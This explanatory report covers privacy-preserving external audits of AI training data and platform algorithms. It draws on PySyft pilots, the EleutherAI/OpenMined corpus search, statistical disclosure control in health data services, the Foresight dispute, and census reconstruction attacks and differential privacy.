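After a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content online. One of its projects used PySyft to study the algorithms that choose what people see on the video site Dailymotion and on LinkedIn. The UK government's case study *OpenMined* says four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies in a phase that ended in November 2023.

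According to OpenDP, which makes privacy software, LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn also set each researcher a privacy budget, which limited how much the answers to their queries could reveal about any one user. At Dailymotion, the researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They submitted their code with an explanation, and the company let it run. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

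OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* also reports that the top 10 percent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 percent of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The results it highlights concern suggestive videos, job postings and fairness rather than extremism, which the Christchurch Call exists to fight.

The government case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That conclusion is too strong, since both companies took part willingly. According to the same page, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

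### A trial on a private training corpus

EleutherAI and OpenMined later tried the method on training data. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted a private corpus of over 200,000 documents. These came from public collections of web pages and instruction-style examples, and from a non-public dataset from the UK's AI Safety Institute. That dataset had many documents about three relatively benign biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous pathogens. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the aim was to find out whether an evaluator could check for such material without being able to read the corpus.

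The evaluator wrote a keyword search that used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which scores a document higher the more often it uses the search words and gives rare words more weight. To calculate a word's weight, the usual version divides the total number of documents by the number that contain the word, then takes the logarithm. Among 200,000 documents, a word found in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7, and a word found in 20 gets about 9.2. The program returns the documents with the highest scores.

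EleutherAI compared the results with the documents it knew to be relevant. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of corpus returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

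The search for "RSV" flagged 0.03 percent of the 200,000 documents, or about 60. At a precision of 0.11, about 7 of them were relevant and 53 were false alarms. Those 7 were 60 percent of all the relevant documents, so the corpus had about 11 and the search missed about 4. EleutherAI thinks "subtilis" did better because people write it in fewer ways. Some of the false alarms may also have come from other meanings of "RSV", such as the Revised Standard Version of the Bible.

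EleutherAI points out that the search was meant to answer a yes-or-no question, and a search can miss 4 documents out of 11 and still correctly answer yes. But when 53 out of 60 hits are wrong, someone has to read the hits before anyone can trust the answer. In the trial, EleutherAI inspected the results and gave the evaluator only a summary. In a real audit, the developer would do that inspection and decide which hits counted against it.

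At the same rate, a full-sized corpus of a billion documents would also yield about 265,000 false alarms, too many to read by hand. The trial shows that the procedure works between two cooperative organisations, but a real audit would need a better search, such as one that compares meanings.

### When a query fails

If an auditor searches for a novel and gets a count of zero, the corpus may not contain it, or the program may have failed because the real files break lines in the middle of sentences and the mock files don't. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that solving problems can be harder and slower when researchers can't see the data. In the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), the answer to whether OpenSAFELY made debugging harder was "Not harder, slower". OpenSAFELY users can at least read log files of what went wrong.

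More realistic mock data would help with debugging, but it could reveal facts about the real data. OpenSAFELY avoids this risk by generating its mock data independently of patients' records. Realistic mock data is also a poor substitute for the real data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that it tends to hide the disparities auditors are looking for.

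EleutherAI and OpenMined's main lesson from their trial was that evaluators should measure how well a search performs before submitting it. They can do this on public corpora such as the K2 Team's or Olmo's, where they can read every hit and look for misses. This works best for web text, because a developer's private fine-tuning data may look quite different.

An auditor could also test a search by having the developer add 100 known documents to a copy of the real corpus. If the search finds 60 of them, its recall for documents of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 percent. EleutherAI suggests that a developer might also release a small sample of documents to help the evaluator understand the results.

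### What the reviewer learns

A program that searches the training data for a novel contains passages from the novel, and one that searches for leaked test questions contains those questions, so the developer's reviewer learns what the auditor suspects. Publishing the code in a public log, as OpenSAFELY does, would reveal this to everyone else too, unless the operator waited until the audit was over.

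The simplest remedy is a neutral reviewer who reads the program and tells the developer only that it is safe to run and what kind of result it returns. The reviewer needs to know enough about the corpus to recognise a trade secret.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a technical solution for tests of AI models. The auditor and the developer each load their code and private files into sealed hardware. Each can black out parts of its code before the other reviews it, and the software certifies that the hidden parts contain only calls to functions on an approved list. The program runs after both sides approve it. If the method were used to search a training corpus, the developer could confirm that the program looks for some text and returns one number, without learning what the text is.

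### Leaks in approved code

An auditor who can hide code from the developer can also hide a leak in it. A leak can be hard to spot even in code that the developer can read. A standard 64-bit number has room for eight characters, so a program that is supposed to return an average could return a number that encodes eight letters of a confidential document. *PASTA-4-PHT* (2024), which covers the analysis of health data, lists other threats, such as code that sends data to an outside server. An attacker could also cause a leak without the auditor's knowledge by tampering with a software library that the program uses. *PASTA-4-PHT* proposes automated security checks of the code before anyone runs it.

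Older systems of this kind have a mixed record. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) reports no breaches of confidentiality in more than 10,000 requests to LISSY, which runs researchers' code on income data. But users of RADL, an Australian system, mounted several coordinated attacks on it to get more control over the data, rather than to identify anyone. Because these systems store every program, the operator can easily prove that a user broke the rules deliberately.

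Developers can block the most obvious leaks by running the code on a machine with no internet connection and a fixed set of checked libraries. Limiting what the code can return helps even more. A program that can only return yes or no leaks at most one bit per run, so copying a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 runs. A short secret could still leak over a few dozen runs, so developers also need to limit the number of runs.

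### Refusal and delay

A developer that doesn't want to answer a question can reject the auditor's program, or keep asking for small changes until the auditor gives up. Even a willing developer may be slow, because somebody has to read the code. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders' access to training data is "currently highly limited", and access to AI systems in general still depends on the developer's discretion.

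The auditor and developer can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on types of query in advance. For a training corpus, these might include counting the documents that contain a supplied passage, or estimating what share of a random sample concerns a given topic. OpenMined says its software can approve some requests automatically and give researchers instant results. Automatic approval would prevent the developer from stalling on those requests.

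*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes that regulators require large online platforms to offer something similar. The system would give each researcher a privacy budget, enforce it without staff reviewing each query, and add random noise to the answers. According to the paper, this is unsuitable for studying individual cases, and the noise can hide small effects. An auditor could use it to estimate how much of a training corpus concerns virology, but not to find one book.

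For unusual questions, someone still has to read the auditor's program. If a neutral reviewer did this by a fixed deadline, the developer couldn't stall the review, but it could still refuse to run the program. Beers and Toner point to a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to provide the data.

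Some audits will still need a secure room, because an auditor who wants to know what a model learned from fine-tuning often can't specify the problem in advance.

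## Checking results before they leave

An auditor may read a training corpus in a secure room or send in a program, but either way an output checker has to approve the results before they leave. Health and statistical services have written detailed rules for these checks. Most of these rules would work on a training corpus, though some would hide what an AI auditor most needs to report.

### Small counts and blanked cells

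If a table shows that one man in a village has HIV, his neighbours may be able to guess who he is. Custodians therefore set a minimum for the counts they release. HIC, the University of Dundee's health data service, expects at least 5 people in each cell of a table. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove counts of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. HBS, which gives researchers access to Northern Ireland's health records, requires at least 10 (HBS, 2026). UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, which covers data from long-running studies of volunteers, also requires at least 10 and rejects zeros, even in a chart or a sentence.

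A zero in a table can reveal something about everyone in a group. OpenSAFELY usually allows zeros, but gives the example of a table showing that no man aged 45 to 49 used condoms.

Blanking one small cell often fails, because readers can calculate it from the rest of the table. An exercise from Safe Researcher Training (2025), a UK course, gives average incomes in two invented towns:

| | Degree | College | School or none | Everyone |
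|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbiton: people | 9 | 11 | 13 | |
| Hobbiton: average | £62,384 | £42,367 | £16,017 | £37,446 |
| Bywater: people | 22 | 29 | 30 | |
| Bywater: average | £98,836 | £28,323 | £12,274 | £41,531 |
| Both towns: average | £88,253 | £32,185 | £13,406 | |

Under a minimum of 10, the Hobbiton graduates fail. Suppose a checker blanks both their number, *n*, and their average income, *x*. The averages at the edge of the table still give two equations:

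(*nx* + 22 × 98,836) / (*n* + 22) = 88,253

(*nx* + 11 × 42,367 + 13 × 16,017) / (*n* + 24) = 37,446

The solution is *n* = 9 and *x* = £62,384, so a reader can recover the blanked values. The checker must also blank some of the edge averages (statisticians call this secondary suppression) or ask the researcher to merge the degree and college groups.

Bywater's 22 graduates pass the minimum, but their average is suspiciously high. If 21 of them earned the same on average as Hobbiton's graduates, the other one earned about £864,000, or 40 percent of the group's total. Anyone who knew that Bywater had one very rich graduate could estimate that person's income this way. Dominance rules deal with this by blocking a total when one contributor supplies too much of it, often more than half. They matter most for business statistics, where a single company can make most of an industry's sales.

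Rounding and minimum counts can also interfere with each other. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* explains that the service used to remove counts of 5 or fewer and round the others to the nearest 5. A published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. The service now removes counts up to 7, so the smallest positive number it publishes is 10, which could mean any count from 8 to 12.

### Regressions and graphs

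A regression estimates how one quantity varies with others, such as how blood pressure rises with age. OpenSAFELY treats the estimates as low-risk because each one normally summarises many people. The exception is an analysis that in effect describes only one or two people. For example, if a researcher releases the average *m* and standard deviation *s* of two people's incomes, anyone can recover both incomes, which are *m* + *s*/√2 and *m* − *s*/√2.

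The checker therefore looks at how much data supports each estimate. HBS (2025) requires more than 10 degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of people minus the number of quantities estimated. A correlation needs at least 10 people and must not be exactly 1, 0 or −1. If a correlation is perfect, someone who knows one of the two values for a person may be able to calculate the other.

For a graph, the checker needs the numbers used to draw it. OpenSAFELY asks researchers to supply the underlying counts and does not accept the argument that a small number is "too small to read" on the page. Scatter plots are a problem because each dot may represent one person. Maximum values are a problem in any format. Another Safe Researcher Training exercise lists the highest income among 150 people as £385,604, which is probably the income of one person.

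### Three documents from supplier X

Two results can each pass these checks and still leak information when combined. Suppose an auditor asks how many documents in a training corpus came from licensed suppliers, and the answer is 4,812. Later the auditor asks for the same count without supplier X, and the answer is 4,809. Both numbers are far above any minimum, but subtracting one from the other, which is called differencing, shows that X supplied three documents. In a medical example from OpenSAFELY, one table shows 8 people in their twenties with heart disease and another shows that 7 of them are men, so exactly one is not.

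Rounding to the nearest 5 turns both of the auditor's answers into 4,810, so the reader learns only that X supplied at most four documents. That would protect a patient well, but a competitor might be quite interested to learn that X supplied almost nothing. If X had supplied 2,000 documents, the rounded answers would be 4,810 and 2,810, and the reader could subtract them to find X's contribution to within four documents. This kind of rounding hides small numbers, but a developer's trade secrets may be large ones.

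Without rounding, a checker can catch differencing only by comparing each new result with the earlier ones. OpenSAFELY recommends rounding repeated reports partly to avoid that work. If a researcher wants to rerun a study with a small change, OpenSAFELY may also make them wait until enough patients have moved between doctors' practices to blur the comparison. Waiting would not help with a finished training corpus, because its documents don't change.

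### Rules or judgement

Custodians disagree about how strictly to apply numerical thresholds. Under a rules-based system, checkers do not release a result with a count below the minimum. They can apply the rules quickly without much statistical training, and researchers know in advance what will pass. OpenSAFELY keeps its rules conservative so that fewer cases need judgement.

But fixed rules are sometimes too loose and sometimes too strict. They would release 4,812 and 4,809 but block a statement that two documents contain the answers to a safety test, even if those documents are harmless public web pages.

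Under the principles-based alternative, the minimum is a starting point, and the checker asks whether this particular result could reveal anything. Green and Ritchie favour principles in data governance generally, arguing that rules about outcomes last longer than rules about methods, which need rewriting whenever the technology changes. They also describe a disagreement about systems that run researchers' code remotely. Bleninger and colleagues found risks in what these systems output and suggested restricting the outputs, while Ritchie replied that the researchers were the problem and that controls on people might work better.

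Ritchie's argument is convincing for economists who want to keep their access and have no dispute with the statistical office. It is less convincing for an AI audit, where the developer may want to suppress a damaging result and can call the refusal a matter of judgement. Relying on judgement also takes longer and needs better-trained checkers.

Most services mix the two approaches. HIC's support team applies simple rules first and passes harder cases to technical specialists. OpenSAFELY allows an exception if a result matters to the study's conclusions and is very unlikely to reveal anything about a person. It expects requests for exceptions to be rare and says it will not tolerate researchers who keep making them.

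### The people and the software

Checking takes a lot of skilled time. The Office for National Statistics' Secure Research Service supports more than 800 projects, and two people independently review every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. (DARE UK is a programme that funds better systems for research on sensitive data.) OpenSAFELY has a core team of a dozen checkers, all of whom also use the platform as researchers, according to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023). The cost of such teams helps explain why UK Biobank ran its platform without an airlock.

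HBS allows its checkers up to 20 working days for final results and five for conference abstracts. An AI auditor who needed each answer before asking the next question could wait 100 working days for five answers. OpenSAFELY usually takes less than a week, which would be much more practical.

There is little published evidence on how often checkers make mistakes, but a second checker should catch many of them. If each checker independently missed 10 percent of problems, only 1 percent would get past both. But both checkers can miss a problem for the same reason. If neither has seen last month's table, neither will notice that a new one makes differencing possible.

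SACRO is free software meant to speed up this work. In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues explain that the researcher uses SACRO's version of an ordinary table-making command, which makes the same table and tests it against limits the custodian has set. The researcher can then redesign the table, request an exception or let the software blank risky cells.

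The checker then opens the results in a separate program that highlights the problem cells and recommends a decision. Slides from DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024) show that a checker who disagrees must write a comment before overriding the recommendation. This leaves a record of why a result was released or withheld, which would be useful in a dispute between an auditor and a developer.

SACRO can cover many kinds of output because it sorts them into classes. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, calls these classes "statbarns". Statistics in the same class have a similar mathematical form, the same risks and the same remedies. A pie chart, for instance, belongs with a table of counts, because both show how many people are in each group.

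Trials of SACRO have gone fairly well, although the results include few numbers. Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish health data service, ran it on real past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The case study gives no error rate for either, so it doesn't show whether the human checker was accurate. Green reports in *Testing SACRO in the wild* that the software failed for some users with old versions of their statistical programs and did not recognize one well-established regression command. The Office for National Statistics got the Python version working but had compatibility problems with the statistical packages Stata and R, according to an early progress report from DARE UK.

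An AI audit could probably use SACRO to check tables of counts, with limits chosen for a training corpus. Researchers can also submit files that SACRO cannot assess, such as text, for a person to review, and quoted passages would still need this review. A person might also need to check pairs of counts that are harmless separately but reveal confidential information together, because the software tests each result as the researcher produces it.

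### Trained models

A checker can count the people behind each number in a table. This check has no useful equivalent for a trained model, which may have billions of numbers, each influenced by many records. A model can also memorise unusual records and repeat them when given the right prompt. Some simple models store training records by design.

Smith and colleagues built tools that attack a model before its release. In one common test, a membership inference attack, the tester tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. For models based on decision trees, they could predict with high accuracy which settings were among the riskiest. This risk was only weakly related to how well the model did its task, so a custodian may often be able to ask for safer settings without losing much accuracy. They had yet to extend the work to more complex models, and they warn that researchers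 have often overstated how well membership attacks work. Passing the tests is also limited reassurance, since someone may develop a better attack after the model is public.

The UK guidance has developed since DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process that runs from project design to the model's release. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, and it includes adversarial testing before release. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* also asks researchers to discuss a model at the start, because a checker who first sees it at the end can do little except approve or reject it.

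Some custodians avoid the problem. Under its May 2026 policy, for example, UK LLC does not let researchers take any AI model out. This is sensible for a service without specialists, since checking models is "very much a specialist activity", according to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*.

A commercial chatbot is a model trained on confidential data, and its developer lets the public query it without any independent check on its outputs. The chatbot is more likely to reveal a document than a rounded total is, which weakens the developer's case for withholding a few totals to protect individual documents. The developer has a stronger case for protecting the data mixture, because users cannot easily extract it from the model.

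### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next medical event, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at two London universities trained it on the records of about 57 million people in England. The records had no names and covered more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. The data and the trained model remain inside the health service's secure environment, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The model's predictions also remain there, according to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the team.

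Keeping the model inside meant that nobody had to clear it for release, but it did not settle whether the researchers should have trained it. In June 2025 doctors' leaders said they had not known that researchers were training an AI model on general practitioners' data collected for COVID-19 research. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Part of the problem was that the approval was broad and old. In *Medical Records*, an answer to a parliamentary question, health minister Merron (2025) explains that the data agreement for the wider research programme predated the group that now advises NHS England on access. In a complaint to the privacy regulator, medConfidential (2025) objected that a project on heart disease and COVID-19 had become an "umbrella" for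 others.

People also disagreed about the risk to patients. NHS England's director of data access acknowledged that it is very hard to be certain nobody could be identified from such rich data, ZME Science reported. The news site DESIblitz reported that the team had not tested whether the model memorised records.

The argument about outputs came later. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked before the pause, and questions the basis for the team's public claims of success. The group is a committed opponent of the project, and the researchers could reply that they were describing the model's potential. NHS England's page is mostly about potential, but it also says that predictions "are validated against real-world data". A researcher's announcement that a model works is a result, even if it contains no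 numbers. Auditors would face the same problem if they told a reporter that a corpus looked fine before anyone had cleared their findings.

medConfidential's answer is to test models inside the secure environment and release only what the researchers learn. A finding that a drug helps a certain type of patient, for example, is something other people can check and challenge. This would suit AI auditors well, because they rarely need to take a model away.

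### What an AI auditor could take out

An AI audit could sort its results into classes, as SACRO does, and agree on a rule for each before the work starts.

| Result | Main risk | What could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to an agreed question | Low, unless the question is about a person | The answer |
| Share of the corpus on one topic | Low | A rounded percentage and its margin of error |
| Number of leaked test questions | Low, but ordinary minimum counts would hide it | Zero, or a narrow range |
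| Quoted passage | Private details, or dangerous instructions | Text the auditor supplied; otherwise a description |
| List of sources | Reveals suppliers to rivals | The type of source, or its name if that is the finding |
| Filter settings | Rivals can copy them and attackers can evade them | How much the filter missed in a test |

The minimum count rule needs the most change. An auditor looking for leaked test questions needs to be able to report a count of zero or two, and UK LLC's rule would block both. OpenSAFELY has a form of rounding that would work better. It leaves zero as zero, reports any count from 1 to 6 as 3, and reports any count from 7 to 12 as 9. Readers can then tell "none" from "some" without learning the exact number.

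A minimum count should also apply to people rather than documents. In a health dataset, a checker can usually count patients, but 500 chats in a training corpus may all come from one user and still pass every minimum listed above. If one user wrote most of the text, the checker should also apply a dominance rule.

Rounding the percentages in a data mixture won't hide it. Even rounded to the nearest 10 points, the K2 Team's two candidate mixes would show 40 and 20 percent web text, so a rival could tell which one the team chose. It is safer to release only the percentage that the auditor's question requires.

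Sometimes an auditor has to check the confidential information itself. Suppose a developer has told a regulator that 30 percent of its corpus is web text, and the auditor has to verify that figure. The auditor can report that the figure is correct to within two percentage points, or that it is wrong by more than ten, without revealing the figure to the public.

As a general rule, the developer could ask the checker to withhold a detail if it can say what harm the detail would do, but the checker would then have to release a less detailed version that still states the finding. If three documents from supplier X contain the answers to a safety test, the auditor can say that a licensed supplier delivered three such documents and name the test. If X is a library of pirated books, the auditor should name it, because the name is the finding. When no less detailed version would answer the question,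 the checker should release the finding even if it reveals a trade secret. But if the full result contains private details or dangerous instructions, it could go to the regulator alone.

How the rule works in practice depends on who applies it. ICODA, an international health data project, required at least two independent reviewers and sent disagreements to a senior one, according to *Output Review Process* by Testa, Postlethwaite and colleagues. For an AI audit, the developer could appoint one reviewer, the auditor another, and a public body the third. The developer's reviewer could still look for trade secrets but could not block a result alone.

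## How many harmless answers add up to a leak

Output checkers can catch simple differencing by comparing a new count with an earlier one. Hundreds of overlapping totals are much harder to track. In a reconstruction attack, someone collects enough of these totals to work out the individual records behind them. The US Census Bureau tried this on its own published tables, and then changed how it protected the next census.

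### Four totals about four users

Suppose a training corpus contains chats from four users, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee. To protect them, the developer answers only questions that cover at least three people. An auditor asks how many users in each group of three mentioned an illness:

| Group | Users who mentioned an illness |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Dee | 1 |
| Ann, Cal, Dee | 2 |
| Ben, Cal, Dee | 1 |

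Each user is in three of the four groups, so the answers add up to three times the number of users who mentioned an illness. The sum is 6, so there are two such users. The first group contains both of them, which rules out Dee. The third group also contains both, which rules out Ben. That leaves Ann and Cal, although no single answer identified anyone.

An obvious defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the answers need to be. Let the secret data be *n* bits, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, where *d*ᵢ is 1 if record *i* has some sensitive property and 0 if it doesn't. A question picks a set *q* of records, and the true answer *a*(*q*) is the sum of their bits. The data custodian returns an altered answer *r*(*q*) that is never off by more than *E*:

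|*r*(*q*) − *a*(*q*)| ≤ *E*

An attacker who can ask about every possible set will get all but at most 4*E* of the records right. The attacker finds any list of bits *c* that fits every answer to within *E*. The true list *d* fits them too, so the totals from *c* and *d* differ by at most 2*E* on any set. On the set of records where *c* has a 1 and *d* has a 0, the totals differ by exactly the number of records in the set, so it has at most 2*E* records. The same is true of the set where *c* has a 0 and *d* has a 1. With a million records and errors of up to 1,000, the attacker would get at least 99.6 percent of the records right.

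That attack takes 2^*n* questions, which is hopeless even for a hundred records. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is more practical. If *E* is much smaller than √*n* (*E* = o(√*n*)), it can recover nearly all the records from about *n* log² *n* randomly chosen questions, with a feasible amount of computing. For a million records, that is a few hundred million questions. No audit team would get that many answers, but a census office publishes far more.

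### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people it counted in 2010, or nearly 500 per person. Many of these statistics describe a single census block, the smallest area on the Bureau's maps, which may have only one resident. Before producing the statistics, the Bureau swapped some households' records between places. It treated the swapped file as confidential, but assumed that tables of totals made from it were safe to publish.

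Abowd, Adams and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They used 34 of the published tables, which count people by sex, age, race and Hispanic origin in each block or tract (a larger area made up of blocks).

The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the person's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents, 12 of them Black and four White. Other tables count the men and women of each race in each age group, and only one list of 16 people fits them all. That list contains one White man, aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knew the address, sex and age of the man in that age group could find his race in the list.

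The team did this for the entire country, using software that finds whole-number solutions to large sets of equations. With ages sorted into 38 groups, only one set of records fitted the tables in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, 91.9 percent of the reconstructed records agreed with the original, unswapped census file by age group, and 46.6 percent agreed on the exact year of age.

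The reconstructed records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to lists that included names. It counted a person as re-identified if the reconstructed race and ethnicity matched that person's census record. Using marketing data sold around 2010, the team re-identified 68 million people, or 24 percent of the list. It also used a list from the census itself to simulate a very well-informed attacker, and re-identified 208.5 million people, or 75.5 percent of that list. The Bureau's earlier estimates for the two attacks were about 17 and 58 percent of the population.

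### How much was chance

Critics replied that an attacker could get many of these matches by guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6 percent of the time. Guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block is right 77.8 percent of the time. Together, these two guesses would match a real person on age, sex, race and ethnicity 40.9 percent of the time. The Bureau's reported figure at the time was 46.48 percent, which is not much higher.

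The later figures support the critics on the overall rate. When Abowd and colleagues guessed that everyone in a block had the block's most common race and ethnicity, they were right for 76 million people on the marketing list, more than the 68 million from the reconstruction. So it is misleading to quote 68 million as the number of people whose secrets the census tables exposed.

The Bureau replies that the average hides the people most at risk. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents are White, so a stranger can guess a resident's race confidently even if that person never filled in a census form. Such a guess does not breach confidentiality, so a fair test has to look for inferences that are possible only because the person's own answers went into the tables.

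Abowd and colleagues therefore selected people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block and were each the only person of their sex and age group there. They kept only blocks with a single possible reconstruction, which left 3.4 million people. With the accurate list, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a reconstructed record and got the race and ethnicity right for 95 percent of those. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5 percent of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20 percent.

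This is a convincing answer, though it applies to far fewer people than the headline figures. It also assumes that the attacker has nearly perfect data on names and ages. With the marketing data, the attack linked only 587,000 of these people, but it was still right about 95 percent of them.

The critics' own figures for small blocks support the same conclusion. In blocks with fewer than ten people, Ruggles and Van Riper found that random guessing got age and sex right 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20 percent of records on all four characteristics. They suggested that the Bureau was effectively guessing the exact age within a five-year group, which would succeed about one time in five. But if guessing the age was the main source of error, the rest of each record must have been right nearly every time.

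Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating that any two reconstructions must be identical in 70 percent of blocks and can differ in at most 20.1 percent of records nationwide. Their calculation used grouped ages, so Muralidhar's objection still partly holds for exact ages.

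Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would go to this trouble to learn a person's age or race, which is often available from voter registration or property records. Abowd and colleagues said applying the same method to other census tables could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not try it.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probability of a published answer. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a randomly altered answer, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

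Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including a particular document makes any answer at most 10.5 percent more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the document was in the corpus would be at most 52.5 percent sure after seeing an answer.

The custodian can meet this limit for a count of documents by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size *x* falls off as e^(−ε|*x*|). One document changes the true count by 1, so it changes the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 14 documents when ε is 0.1.

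Adding noise reduces accuracy only slightly when the topic is common. In a random sample of 10,000 documents with about 500 on virology, random sampling alone gives the count a standard deviation of 22. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 raises that to 26. But if the auditor wants to know whether three documents contain the answers to a safety test, the same noise makes the count useless.

The custodian also has to limit the total privacy loss across all answers. If one answer has a privacy loss of at most ε₁ and another has at most ε₂, the two together have at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. The total that the custodian allows is the privacy budget, and once auditors have used it up, they get no more answers.

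Two hundred answers at ε = 0.1 use a total privacy budget of 20. As e^20 is about 485 million, the guarantee would then allow the answers to turn odds of a million to one against a suspicion into odds of 485 to one in its favour. Most sets of answers would reveal far less than that. But if an auditor asks the same question 200 times and gets fresh noise each time, averaging the answers removes most of the noise, reducing its standard deviation from 14.1 to 14.1/√200, or 1.0.

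A more generous way to add up the losses accepts a small probability that the limit fails. With that probability set at one in a million, the losses from 200 answers add up to about 9.5 instead of 20, but e^9.5 is still more than 13,000. To keep the simple total at 1, the custodian would have to give each answer an ε of 0.005, which would give the noise a standard deviation of 283 documents.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

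The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the detailed tables of the 2020 census. It added noise to the local figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), early tests alarmed many users of the data, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the change. The suit failed to stop it, and states drew their maps from the noisy figures.

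Abowd and colleagues estimated the 2020 system's benefits and drawbacks by running it on the 2010 responses. Among the most exposed people whom the attack could still link to a record, its accuracy fell from 95 percent to 22 percent, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all households instead would have left the attack's accuracy at 78 percent.

The protection made the records less accurate. Only 37 percent of the protected records agreed with the real ones on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The figure was 8 percent in blocks with fewer than ten people and 76 percent in blocks with at least 1,000. Figures for a single tiny block are therefore poor, but figures for a voting district made up of many blocks are much better, because many of the errors cancel out.

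The two sides also had different uses in mind. Abowd and colleagues consider the data accurate enough for drawing districts, though Abowd is defending his own decision, since he led the adoption of the system as the Bureau's chief scientist. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that the errors would make the census much less useful for social, economic and health research. Both may be right, because a researcher studying a small minority in a rural county depends on the figures that noise distorts most.

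In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the U.S. Census Bureau, banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that it may now protect statistics only by making them less detailed or, as a last resort, withholding them. The ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The published 2020 figures stay as they are, and a trial product to help design the 2030 census is due in mid-2027.

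A Commerce Department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026), a pioneer of differential privacy, and other computer scientists replied that the order would lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Some people with no stake in the method are worried too. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) reported in August that the order had indefinitely delayed data from the American Community Survey, one of the Census Bureau's main surveys.

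The order doesn't apply to AI audits, or even to what outside researchers publish from the census laboratories. But an auditor and a developer could easily have the same dispute. If they agree on the amount of noise before the first query, neither can later blame the noise for a result they dislike.

### Why noise leaves the mixture exposed

A privacy budget does very little to hide a developer's data mixture, because its guarantee covers only one document. Removing one document from the corpus changes the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing a group of *k* documents one at a time multiplies these factors, so the guarantee for the whole group is only e^(*k*ε).

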